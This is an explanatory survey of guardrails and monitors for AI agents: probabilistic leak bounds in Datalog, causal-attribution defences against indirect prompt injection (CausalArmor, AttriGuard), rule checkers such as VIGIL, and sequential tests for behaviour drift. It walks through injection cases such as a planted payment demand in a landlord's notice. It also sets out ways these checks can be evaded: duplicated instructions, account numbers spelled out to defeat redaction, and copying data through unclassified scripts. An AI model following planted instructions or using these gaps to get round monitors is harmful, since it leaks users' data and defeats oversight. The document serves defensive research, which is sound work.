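When an agent emails a file to another company, it may leak confidential data, depending on which documents it copied into the file earlier in the run and on whether a redaction tool removed what it should have. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) proposes a guardrail that traces where the file's contents came from, computes an upper limit on the probability that they include confidential data, and blocks the email if this limit is too high. The guardrail doesn't need to predict the agent's next move from past runs, as a Markov chain does, because the agent is already about to send the email and only the file's contents are uncertain.

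### Facts and rules

The guardrail represents the run in Datalog, a language of facts and rules that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. A fact is a statement such as sensitive(b), meaning that file b contains confidential data. A rule derives new facts from existing ones, for example:

sensitive(Y) :- sensitive(X), copied(X, Y)

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so file Y is sensitive if file X is sensitive and the agent copied X to Y. A Datalog program applies its rules until no new facts appear. If b is sensitive and the agent copies b to c and then c to d, the program first derives that c is sensitive and then that d is. With a finite set of facts, this process always ends and gives a single result, which matters for a guardrail that must decide before the agent acts.

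*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guardrail that uses Datalog and works with definite facts. One of its rules blocks a message to an outside address if the message depends on both untrusted content and confidential data. Suppose a vendor's document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens an internal file and tries to send an email. Each step could be part of normal work, but FORGE records what each action may depend on, so it can trace the email back to both sources and block it. The language model doesn't have to recognise the attack. FORGE counts everything that may have influenced the email, whereas CausalArmor, covered in the next section, tries to identify which input did influence it.

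Palumbo and colleagues guarantee correct enforcement only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it uses are true. The second condition is hard to meet when a classifier supplies the facts. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing protected information and another a 0.25 probability. A guardrail that flags only messages above 0.5 treats both as harmless and lets the agent send them to an outside service. But the probability that at least one contains protected information is 0.59 if the two are independent. It could be as high as 0.70 if they never both contain it, or as low as 0.45 if the second contains it only when the first does.

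### Redacting, combining and sending

In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to redact file a, combine it with file b and send the result to a vendor. A classifier estimates that file a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

The guardrail sorts commands into five types by what they do to confidential data. A command may pass the data on, merge data from two files, remove the data (though removal can fail), create a clean file or create a sensitive one. Each command adds a rule to a graph, where arrows run from the facts a rule uses to the fact it derives. The graph resembles the fault trees used for vehicles.

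| Command | The new file is sensitive if | Probability if all facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact a | a is sensitive and the redaction fails | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Combine the result with b | the redacted file or b is sensitive | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| Copy the combined file | the combined file is sensitive | 0.272 | 0.300 |

If the events are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting cases in which both parts are sensitive.

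The worst case keeps the three original probabilities but lets the facts be correlated in any way. The following combination produces the most leaks.

| Share of cases | a sensitive | b sensitive | Redaction fails | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.1 | No | No | No | No |

Here the redaction fails only when there is something to redact and b would not have caused a leak. Each failure therefore causes a leak that would not otherwise have happened, so the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300.

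If the company blocks any transfer with a leak probability of 0.3 or more, a guardrail that assumes independence allows this one, but a guardrail that uses the worst case blocks it. The leak probability is close to the threshold, so the decision also depends on how the engineers measured the failure rate. If they tested the tool only on sensitive files, 0.1 is the probability of failure given that a is sensitive. The redacted file is then sensitive with probability exactly 0.09, the worst-case leak probability is 0.29, and both guardrails allow the transfer.

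In other cases, assuming independence gives a less accurate figure. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, and each run fails with probability 0.1, then both would fail with probability 0.01 if the failures were independent. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure may still be 0.1. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example with illustrative figures. A patient has chest pain but has not yet had any tests. The probability of an abnormal heart tracing is 0.03, and the probability of a high level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, is 0.02. If the two were independent, both would occur with probability 0.0006. But a patient with chest pain and high troponin has an abnormal tracing with probability 0.9, so the correct figure is 0.018,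 thirty times as high. Accounting for this correlation raises the estimated probability of heart disease from 0.07% to between 1.5% and 2.1%.

Adding a fog node solved this problem for the car's camera and laser scanner, but engineers may not know the common cause in other cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore assume the worst correlations that are consistent with the known probabilities.

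### From an exact limit to a fast one

To find the exact worst case, a computer assigns a share to every combination of true and false facts, as in the second table. The shares must add up to 1, match the known probabilities and be zero for combinations that break a rule. Among the assignments that meet these conditions, the computer finds the one with the largest total share of leaks. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The method also works if the engineers know only a range for each probability.

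The calculation covers every combination of facts, so with many facts it takes too long to run before every email the agent sends. The redaction example has six facts, three original and three derived, which give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each further fact doubles the number, so 50 facts give about 10¹⁵.

The faster method tracks only the probability that each fact is true and that each pair of facts is true together. For 50 facts, that is 1,326 numbers, including a constant. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any rule with more inputs can be split into two-input steps. For example, the probability that a combined file is sensitive is the sum of the probabilities that each of its two parts is sensitive, minus the probability that both are.

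The pair probabilities must also be consistent with each other, but checking this fully would be as hard as the original problem, so the method uses a weaker test. If we give each fact a positive or negative number and add up the numbers of the facts that are true, plus a constant, the average of the square of this sum cannot be negative, whatever numbers we choose. A table of pair probabilities that meets this condition is called positive semidefinite, and an optimisation problem with this condition is a semidefinite program.

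Some impossible tables pass the test. For example, a table might say that each of three facts is true with probability 0.5 and that any two are true together with probability 0.125. Each pair then disagrees, with one fact true and the other false, with probability 0.75, which makes 2.25 disagreeing pairs on average. The table is impossible because three yes-or-no facts can't have more than two disagreeing pairs.

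The faster method can safely pass some tables that describe impossible situations, because it also passes every table that describes a possible one. The maximum it finds is therefore at least as high as the exact worst case. If this maximum is within the limit, so is the true risk, provided that the original probabilities are correct. However, the guardrail may block an action that the exact calculation would have allowed.

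Engineers can narrow the bounds on the chance of a leak by declaring that two facts are independent, or that one being true makes the other more or less likely. For instance, files from the same folder may well contain the same confidential data.

### Results on recorded commands

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the guardrail on 197 recorded runs from Intercode, a set of tasks with terminal commands, and 377 from ATBench, in which agents use a wider range of tools. The Intercode runs don't send data anywhere, so the researchers added a final step that shares the last file. They generated the probability ranges and the failure rates for redaction at random, without running a classifier on the files. They excluded every task with more than 12 input facts and rules in total, because they needed the exact worst case for comparison.

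They compared the semidefinite method with three others:

- Praline, the program by Wang and colleagues, which also allows for correlations but narrows its limits through repeated calls to a slower solver;
- a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every fact at random 10,000 times as if the facts were independent;
- a yes-or-no engine, which first converts each probability into true or false at the best-performing threshold.

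The table shows the results for a limit of 0.2. Precision is the share of blocked actions whose exact worst case exceeded the limit, and recall is the share of actions over the limit that the method blocked.

| Method | Intercode precision | Intercode recall | ATBench precision | ATBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
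| Monte Carlo | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Yes-or-no engine | 0.986 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

The semidefinite method made no mistakes at this limit. At a limit of 0.8, it blocked a few ATBench actions unnecessarily, with a precision of 0.983. It took 221 milliseconds on average for Intercode and 303 for ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline, which sometimes reached the 15-second timeout. These times don't include running a classifier on each file, which a real guardrail would have to do.

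The paper calls recall "security" and precision "utility", but it scores both against the exact worst case, without checking whether a file would really have leaked anything. Monte Carlo's recall of 0.600 means that it allowed 40% of the actions whose risk could have exceeded the limit under the least favourable correlation, not that it let through 40% of actual leaks. A method with a precision of 1.000 could still keep users from getting their work done, because blocking a harmless email counts as correct whenever its worst-case risk is above the limit. The experiment shows that the fast method closely matches the slow one on small problems, but it cannot show whether the worst case is the right standard.

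A second experiment suggests that the independence assumption only partly explains the simulation's poor recall. In the first comparison, the simulation drew each probability at random from its range. When it used the top of each range instead, still assuming independence, its recall on Intercode rose from 0.600 to 0.958 at a limit of 0.2, but only from 0.702 to 0.830 at a limit of 0.5.

Assuming independence can also make a guardrail too strict. When the researchers declared that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, the simulation's precision at a limit of 0.2 fell to 0.606, so about four in ten of its blocks were unnecessary. If two files are sensitive in exactly the same cases, combining them adds no risk, but the simulation's estimate of the risk still rises. The semidefinite method used the declared correlations and had a precision of 0.982.

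Solko-Breslin and colleagues also ran six cryptography tasks that involve checking whether a program might reveal a secret through the way it shares processor registers. Both correlation-aware methods were fully accurate on these tasks, but the semidefinite method took 1,927 milliseconds, compared with 330 for Praline.

### Fifty nearly harmless files

The guardrail's main weakness is that the worst case grows quickly as an agent combines files, and excluding large tasks hid this. For example, an agent might compile a report from 50 files, each with a 0.02 probability of being sensitive.

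| How the files are related | Probability that the report is sensitive |
|---|---|
| All sensitive in the same cases | 0.02 |
| Independent | 0.64 |
| Never two sensitive at once | 1.0 |

Without more information, the guardrail has to use the last row, so it blocks the report at any limit below 1. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could combine at most five such files. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound can approach 1.0 in long runs even when every initial probability is tiny. They attribute this to missing information about correlations rather than to their faster method, and they are right, because the exact calculation also gives 1.0 here.

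Other runtime monitors have trouble with long runs too. Dantas and colleagues found that their guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

A better classifier would help more than declaring correlations. Even if the engineers knew that the 50 files were independent, the probability for the report would still be 0.64. If they declared only that the files tend to be sensitive together, the worst case would still be at least 0.64. If a better classifier could reduce the probability for each file to 0.002, the worst case for the report would be 0.1.

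Justifying such low figures takes a lot of testing, though. The paper uses a standard statistical upper limit on a tool's failure rate that accounts for the number of trials. If a redaction tool never failed in 100 trials, the calculation would use a failure probability of 0.03, at 95% confidence. Justifying 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The guardrail could also request a person's approval for an action when its calculation becomes too slow. But people who receive many requests may start approving them without checking them, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that frequent interruptions defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

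### An attacker who makes redaction fail

The guardrail accounts for an attacker who may plant instructions in documents or be the agent's user. The attacker knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but cannot bypass the guardrail or change its policy. The attacker is also assumed to be unable to influence how often the tools fail.

The last assumption is much harder to defend than the others. Suppose the redaction tool fails on 10% of test files, but an attacker gets the agent to write account numbers out in words, which the tool never recognises, so redaction fails every time. In the paper's example, the guardrail would still calculate a worst case of 0.300, although the redacted file alone is sensitive with probability 0.9. Considering every possible correlation doesn't help, because the calculation fixes the failure probability at 0.1. The staff's deletion logs were misleading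 for a similar reason.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption would be reasonable if the tools receive input only from trusted sources that an attacker cannot reach, or if the tools are robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave testing this to others. But protection matters most when an agent reads untrusted documents. The first condition fails in that case, so the guarantee depends on the robustness of the classifier and the redaction tool.

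### Rules with weights

Probabilities can also describe the rules instead of the facts. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and gives each rule a weight. Tools and language models then determine which facts are true in the current situation. ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each world is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the rules it satisfies. This is called a Markov logic network. ShieldAgent allows the action if acting is more probable than not acting by at least a set margin.

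Suppose an agent is about to publish a project that contains a password. One rule, with weight 2, forbids publishing passwords. Another, with weight 1, requires the agent to carry out the user's request. Publishing satisfies only the second rule and refusing satisfies only the first, so publishing gets a probability of e / (e + e²) = 0.27 and refusing gets 0.73. With a margin of zero, ShieldAgent blocks the action. If training had lowered the first weight to 0.5, publishing would get 0.62 and ShieldAgent would let the agent publish the password.

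Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because the rules may be inaccurate or differ in importance, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. On their benchmark of about 3,000 runs by web agents, a simpler method that flags a run whenever a language model finds any broken rule raised false alarms on 15% to 18% of safe runs. ShieldAgent averaged 4.8%, and its accuracy was about 91%. In a live test on GitLab, a site for software projects, ShieldAgent raised the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half still broke a rule. It took more than 30 seconds per run in the benchmark, partly because it has to establish the facts. The times for the semidefinite method exclude that step.

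ShieldAgent's probabilities differ in meaning from those in R(s). Training adjusts the weights to separate safe actions from unsafe ones in labelled examples, so a probability of 0.27 is not the chance that publishing causes harm. A company could not compare it with a harm threshold C, and ShieldAgent does not bound the probability of a leak.

### Rules without probabilities

Many rules don't need probabilities. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) enforces the instructions that come with "skills", packages of tools and documentation that extend what an agent can do. One such rule applies to software that finds moving objects in a car's camera images. The software first estimates how the camera moved, and the rule requires the agent to check this estimate before any other step uses it. In a recorded run, each call looked correct on its own, but the agent skipped that check and validated only the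 final output, so the result relied on an unverified estimate.

VIGIL converts the run into a list of events with their order and inputs. It uses a solver to test whether the list contradicts the rule that this same estimate must be checked before it is used. The result is yes or no, and VIGIL also identifies the call that broke the rule.

On 152 runs that people had labelled, VIGIL found 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec, which checks each action as the agent proposes it, found 34 violations, and a language model that read the whole run found 48. VIGIL's final check took 0.27 seconds, but the whole process took 4.38 seconds because a language model first has to translate the documentation into rules. In one translation, the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single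 appointment.

This is better evidence of practical value than the tests of the semidefinite method, because the labels record actual violations. However, Li and colleagues left out runs with ambiguous rules or insufficient evidence, which probably made the task easier. They also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, where 34 of its 44 alerts were real violations.

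VIGIL can confirm that an agent redacted a file before sending it, but not that the redaction worked. In the redaction example, a rule requiring this order would allow the email however often the tool fails. The semidefinite method accounts for these failures. It makes sense to use yes-or-no rules for the order of steps, which the trace records with certainty, and to reserve probabilities for questions about what a file contains.

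### Inside a script

Both kinds of guardrail depend on knowing what each command does. VIGIL missed one violation because an agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which created an archive without encryption and then immediately deleted the original file. The rules required a check between these two steps, but the trace contained only the call to the script.

The semidefinite method has the same difficulty, because it must assign every command to one of its five types. Intercode has some of the simplest tasks of any terminal benchmark, yet Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model some of its commands by hand, such as xargs, which runs other commands. Deployed agents often write a new script and run it immediately, so nobody can classify it beforehand. A guardrail could treat every file that an unknown script produces as sensitive, but it would block the agent from sending most of its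 work. If it treated those files as clean, an attacker could get any document past it by having the agent copy the document with a script.

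## Tracing which input caused an agent's action

The guardrails in the previous section track what a file may contain, but not why an agent tries to send it. An agent may follow a planted instruction, like the one hidden in the vendor's document, as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that tests whether the user's request or some outside text led the agent to its next action.

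This implies a causal specification: the agent may take an action only if the user's request is the main cause of that action. Kim and colleagues say in their conference slides, *Causal Armor* (2026), that the agent should act because the user asked it to. The same payment can therefore be inside the permitted region if the user requested it but outside if text on a web page prompted it. Applying this specification doesn't require estimating how much harm the payment would do.

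### Removing one input at a time

CausalArmor lets the agent search and read freely, and checks a proposed tool call only if it would write, send or execute something. The check has five steps.

1. A language model computes the log-probability of the call given everything the agent has seen.
2. The check removes the user's request and recomputes the log-probability. It then restores the request and does the same for each tool result, such as a web page or an email.
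3. The drop in log-probability measures how much the missing input X supported the call: Δ_X = log P(call | all inputs) − log P(call | all inputs except X).
4. The check divides each drop by the length of the call, because longer calls tend to produce larger drops.
5. If the drop for a tool result is larger than the drop for the user's request, another language model removes any instructions from that result, and the agent chooses its action again.

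Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and the agent proposes to email the user's files to a stranger. The figures in this example are invented.

| Inputs | Log-probability of the call | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1 | 0.37 | |
| All except the user's request | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| All except the web page | −9 | 0.0001 | 8 |

The page makes the call about 3,000 times as probable, and the request only 1.6 times. The page is the main cause, so CausalArmor cleans it. Dividing both drops by the same length doesn't change which is larger. Removing an input is an intervention, and unlike a doctor with a patient, an engineer can rerun the agent on the same case as often as needed.

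Designers can make the test stricter with a margin τ. CausalArmor then cleans a tool result S whenever Δ_S > Δ_U − τ, where Δ_U is the drop for the user's request. At τ = 0 the test is simply Δ_S > Δ_U, and at a very large τ CausalArmor cleans every tool result.

Many commercial models don't provide the probability of a given call, so a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, stands in and computes the drops in a single batch. This requires the same text to influence both models similarly. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins reproduce a large model's drops less accurately. But the test depends only on which drop is larger, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters led to almost perfect defence.

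Cleaning the text is sometimes not enough. In one test, a user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice, which announced a rent increase and contained a planted demand for a payment. The agent had already accepted the demand in its reasoning, so it sent the money even after the notice was cleaned. CausalArmor therefore also blanks out the agent's reasoning from the first flagged text onwards. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

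### Comparison with always-on filters

Kim and colleagues tested the guardrail on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office and chat tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro under the benchmark's standard attack. PromptArmor cleans every tool result, DRIFT also checks every decision against a plan, and PiGuard is a trained classifier that masks suspicious text.

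| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Relative time, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 90.4% | 5.1% |
| PiGuard | 65.0% | 1.06 | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 83.4% | 0.1% |
| DRIFT | 81.1% | 5.82 | 70.7% | 3.9% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 87.1% | 0.1% |

CausalArmor stopped no more attacks here than PromptArmor did, but it delayed the agent less and let it complete more tasks. The agent still completed about six percentage points fewer harmless tasks than it did with no defence. According to the slides, computing the drops added a delay of about 10%. The total delay was 22%, so cleaning during harmless runs probably accounts for much of the rest.

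Gemini 3 Pro resists most of these fixed attacks without a guardrail, so adding one can improve little. The attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and CausalArmor reduced this to 0.6%. A harder test used DoomArena, where an attacking language model follows the conversation in a simulated shop and rewrites the product catalogue in response. In this test, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapts its text to the conversation but doesn't try to lower the drop that the text produces.

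Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a run of T steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

M is the number of harmful tools. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours that action over a harmful one. With 20 steps, five harmful tools and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.0045. The proof assumes that the cleaning worked, so the limit doesn't apply if the test misses a planted instruction and leaves it uncleaned. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore class CausalArmor as a heuristic that cannot guarantee compliance with a policy.

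### Two pages with the same instruction

The test can miss an instruction that appears twice, such as when the agent has read two pages and either one would have been enough to make it send the email.

| Inputs removed | Log-probability of the call | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | |
| User's request | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| First page | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second page | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Both pages | −9 | 8 |

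Removing only one page changes almost nothing, as with the two agents that each leaked the same file. Neither page appears to have caused the email, and the user's request, with a drop of 0.5, appears to be the main cause, even though the user never wanted the email.

Duplicates can occur without an attacker. An email thread often quotes the same message several times, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that masks parts of a page to find the source of an answer and discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of questions whose fact appeared only once, compared with 37% of those whose fact had a copy.

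The agent can also make the second copy itself. In the landlord case, the agent's notes were enough to trigger the payment even after the notice was clean. As Kim and colleagues describe the algorithm, the check removes a tool result but leaves such notes in place, so it could miss the influence of the text they came from. Blanking out the reasoning doesn't help, because the algorithm does that only after the check has flagged something.

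Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor still caught attackers in AgentDojo who spread an instruction over several texts. They explain that one decisive passage usually triggers the action. This is plausible when the agent needs every part of the instruction, because removing any part then stops the call, and each part shows a large drop. We can't infer much about duplicates from these results, because any one copy is enough to trigger the call.

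A positive margin would help in the example. With τ = 1 on the scale of the table, CausalArmor would clean both pages, because 0.1 is more than 0.5 − 1. Whenever the request's drop is below τ, the rule cleans every text that supports the call at all. Kim and colleagues didn't want to treat weak support from the user alone as a sign of attack, since it also occurs when the model is merely confused, but a positive margin has nearly that effect. The margin helps less when the request strongly supports most of the call and the outside text changes only a detail.

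### Joint causes

Removing one input and seeing whether the action still happens is a but-for test, which courts also use. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the test's weakness with a forest fire. Lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned the forest down on its own, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation, which the section on harm applied to the failing disk, has three versions. The two older versions let us suppose that other things had been different when we test whether something is a cause. If the second page had been absent, whether the agent sent the email would have depended on the first page, so the first page is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second page is a cause too.

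In the 2015 version, we may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. A set of inputs is then a cause if it meets three conditions:

- the inputs were present and the action happened;
- changing all of them would have prevented the action, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Removing only one page changes nothing, but removing both stops the email, so the cause is the two pages together and not either one alone. This answer is more useful for a guardrail because removing the texts in the joint cause stops the action. The older versions can also count things that played no part in the outcome as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, they count a bodyguard's antidote as a cause of his employer's survival even though nobody had poisoned the coffee.

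What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. When Halpern adds variables that record how the fire started, the lightning and the match each become a cause under the 2015 version too. For an agent, such variables would have to describe how the two pages combined inside the language model, which its inputs and outputs don't reveal.

These definitions don't assign degrees of causation, so they can't identify a *main* cause. Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the variable in question. Each of the two pages gets 1/2, and each of ten identical pages would get 1/10. A guardrail that compared single pages with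 the user's request would therefore assign each page less responsibility the more often the instruction appeared, so it would have to assess the pages as a group.

### The cost of testing combinations

For an agent with 20 tool results, CausalArmor scores 22 versions of the input. Testing every combination of tool results would mean scoring 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. The problem is even harder in general under the original definition, although *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) notes that it is also NP-complete when every variable has only two values.

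*Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses fast logic solvers to check causes in causal models with yes-or-no variables. These solvers need the causal model's equations, but no short equations describe when a language model will send an email, so testing each combination of inputs requires another run of the language model.

Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit, have the same problem. They average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. In the two-page example, with the request always present, the first page to arrive adds 7.9 and the second adds 0.1, so each page gets 4, well above the request's 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest approximate Shapley values for future work.

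Another option is to estimate causal influence from a random sample of combinations, as Urbaniak and colleagues do. They prove that, under certain conditions, an input's exact score is positive only if the input is an actual cause. But a limited sample can miss a rare combination that matters, which is the kind an attacker would look for.

The search can use fewer runs if removing text never makes the call more likely. The guardrail first removes all 20 tool results. If the call disappears, it puts them back one at a time, taking a result out again whenever the call returns. After 21 runs, the results still missing form a joint cause. The runs must happen one after another, so they would delay the agent more than a single batch would. The assumption can fail, for instance if one page warns the agent about the other.

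*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching for the responsible text by weakening the instructions in all outside text at once, including any duplicates. It reruns the agent's latest step with the weakened text and flags the original call if the agent no longer makes it. In the paper's tests, AttriGuard stopped all fixed attacks, with a loss of about 3% in completed tasks, and used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. Attackers who knew the defence and optimised against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in that test.

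### Influence without permission

Even if CausalArmor's causal test were perfect, its rule for flagging inputs would be questionable. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The agent could hardly guess the number without the tool's result, so removing the result might cause a drop of 19, while removing the request might cause a drop of 5. CausalArmor would flag the result, although the user chose the recipient and the tool supplied only her account number.

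In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases like this. In each pair, the agent makes the same authorised call, but a required value comes from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. Moving the value to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with two scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. A threshold that flagged no authorised calls missed most of the unauthorised ones. Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct CausalArmor's score from its published description because the code was not available. They also designed the cases to isolate this effect.

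The practical damage is smaller than these results suggest, because CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the text, and the cleaning model has instructions to keep relevant facts. If it keeps Alice's account number, the false alarm only causes a delay. AttriGuard, however, can block the call. In the same 24 cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in live runs with conflicting outside text, where it reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%.

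A rule that the user must have named the recipient would test permission directly, and a data-flow guardrail could enforce it. Such a rule is harder to write when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. He and colleagues exclude requests such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because anyone who can edit the file can then add tasks that the user has, in a sense, authorised. Similarly, the user had told the agent to follow the landlord's notice, so the notice was both a legitimate cause of the change in rent and the source of the planted payment. The influence scores could direct CausalArmor to the notice, but the cleaning model had to pick out which of the two instructions the user would have wanted.

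## Detecting a change in behaviour from a stream of actions

CausalArmor and AttriGuard examine one action at a time, but an agent can change for the worse without taking any action that a guardrail would block. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the file agent's actions as questionable, such as deleting a file that someone opened last week, and the company approved the agent with this rate. If the rate rises to 3% after an update, the agent no longer behaves as the company approved, even though no single action breaks a rule. There is little research on such changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that mainly concern whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

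### Weighing each action

The simplest test compares the hypothesis that the rate of flagged actions is still 1% with the hypothesis that it has risen to 3%. A flagged action is three times as probable under the second hypothesis, so it multiplies the evidence for a change by 3. An unflagged action multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. The evidence starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100.

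If the rate has become 3%, the logarithm of the evidence grows per action by an average of

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99) = 0.0132

Since ln 100 is 4.6, the alarm takes roughly 350 actions to go off. By then the classifier has flagged ten or eleven of them, compared with three or four before the update.

If the rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99), which equals 1. The inequality behind the harm bound therefore applies, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often somebody checks the evidence.

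Repeating an ordinary significance test as data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Across 20 separate batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance grows more slowly if the batches overlap, but it still grows with each test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) re-ran a common test of this kind after every new observation in streams where nothing had changed. It raised false alarms in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test with its false alarm rate limited to 10% raised them in 3% of streams on the first dataset.

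The same kind of ratio can monitor a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method in which a verifier scores the run after each step. E-valuator divides the probability of these scores in failed runs by their probability in successful ones and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold.

### Comparing a model with its approved version

An auditor seldom knows in advance what the new behaviour will look like. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, therefore let a small neural network learn what to look for. The auditor keeps access to the approved model and sends the same prompts to it and to the current model. A scoring function rates every response between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The null hypothesis is

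D(P, P′) ≤ ε

where P and P′ are the distributions of scores from the approved and the current model, D is a distance between them, and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the auditor accepts. With ε = 0, any change counts.

The test treats evidence as the wealth W of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis.

1. The network φ trains on all earlier scores. It learns to give high values to scores typical of the approved model and low values to scores typical of the current one.
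2. The next prompt produces a score b from the approved model and b′ from the current one. The test multiplies W by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
3. If W reaches 1/α, the test raises an alarm. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

Suppose φ is 0.2 for a mild response from the approved model and −0.1 for a toxic one from the current model. With ε = 0, W is multiplied by 1.3. If both responses get the same score, W doesn't change.

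The auditor may check W after every prompt because the network fixes its bet before it receives the new scores. Richter and colleagues define D as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. Under the null hypothesis, the gap therefore averages at most ε, so the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε) / e^ε, which never exceeds 1. By the same inequality as before, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. A badly trained network slows detection of a change but doesn't add false alarms.

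### Tests on toxicity

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe responses to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With ε = 0, α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions further from the original needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds. When both sets of responses came from the same original model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

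A second experiment shows that a change can happen by accident. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks, such as describing computer code, without trying to affect toxicity. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance that different sampling settings produce in the same model. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a change in all five new models in every run. One of the five was more toxic than a model whose developer had deliberately trained it to refuse less.

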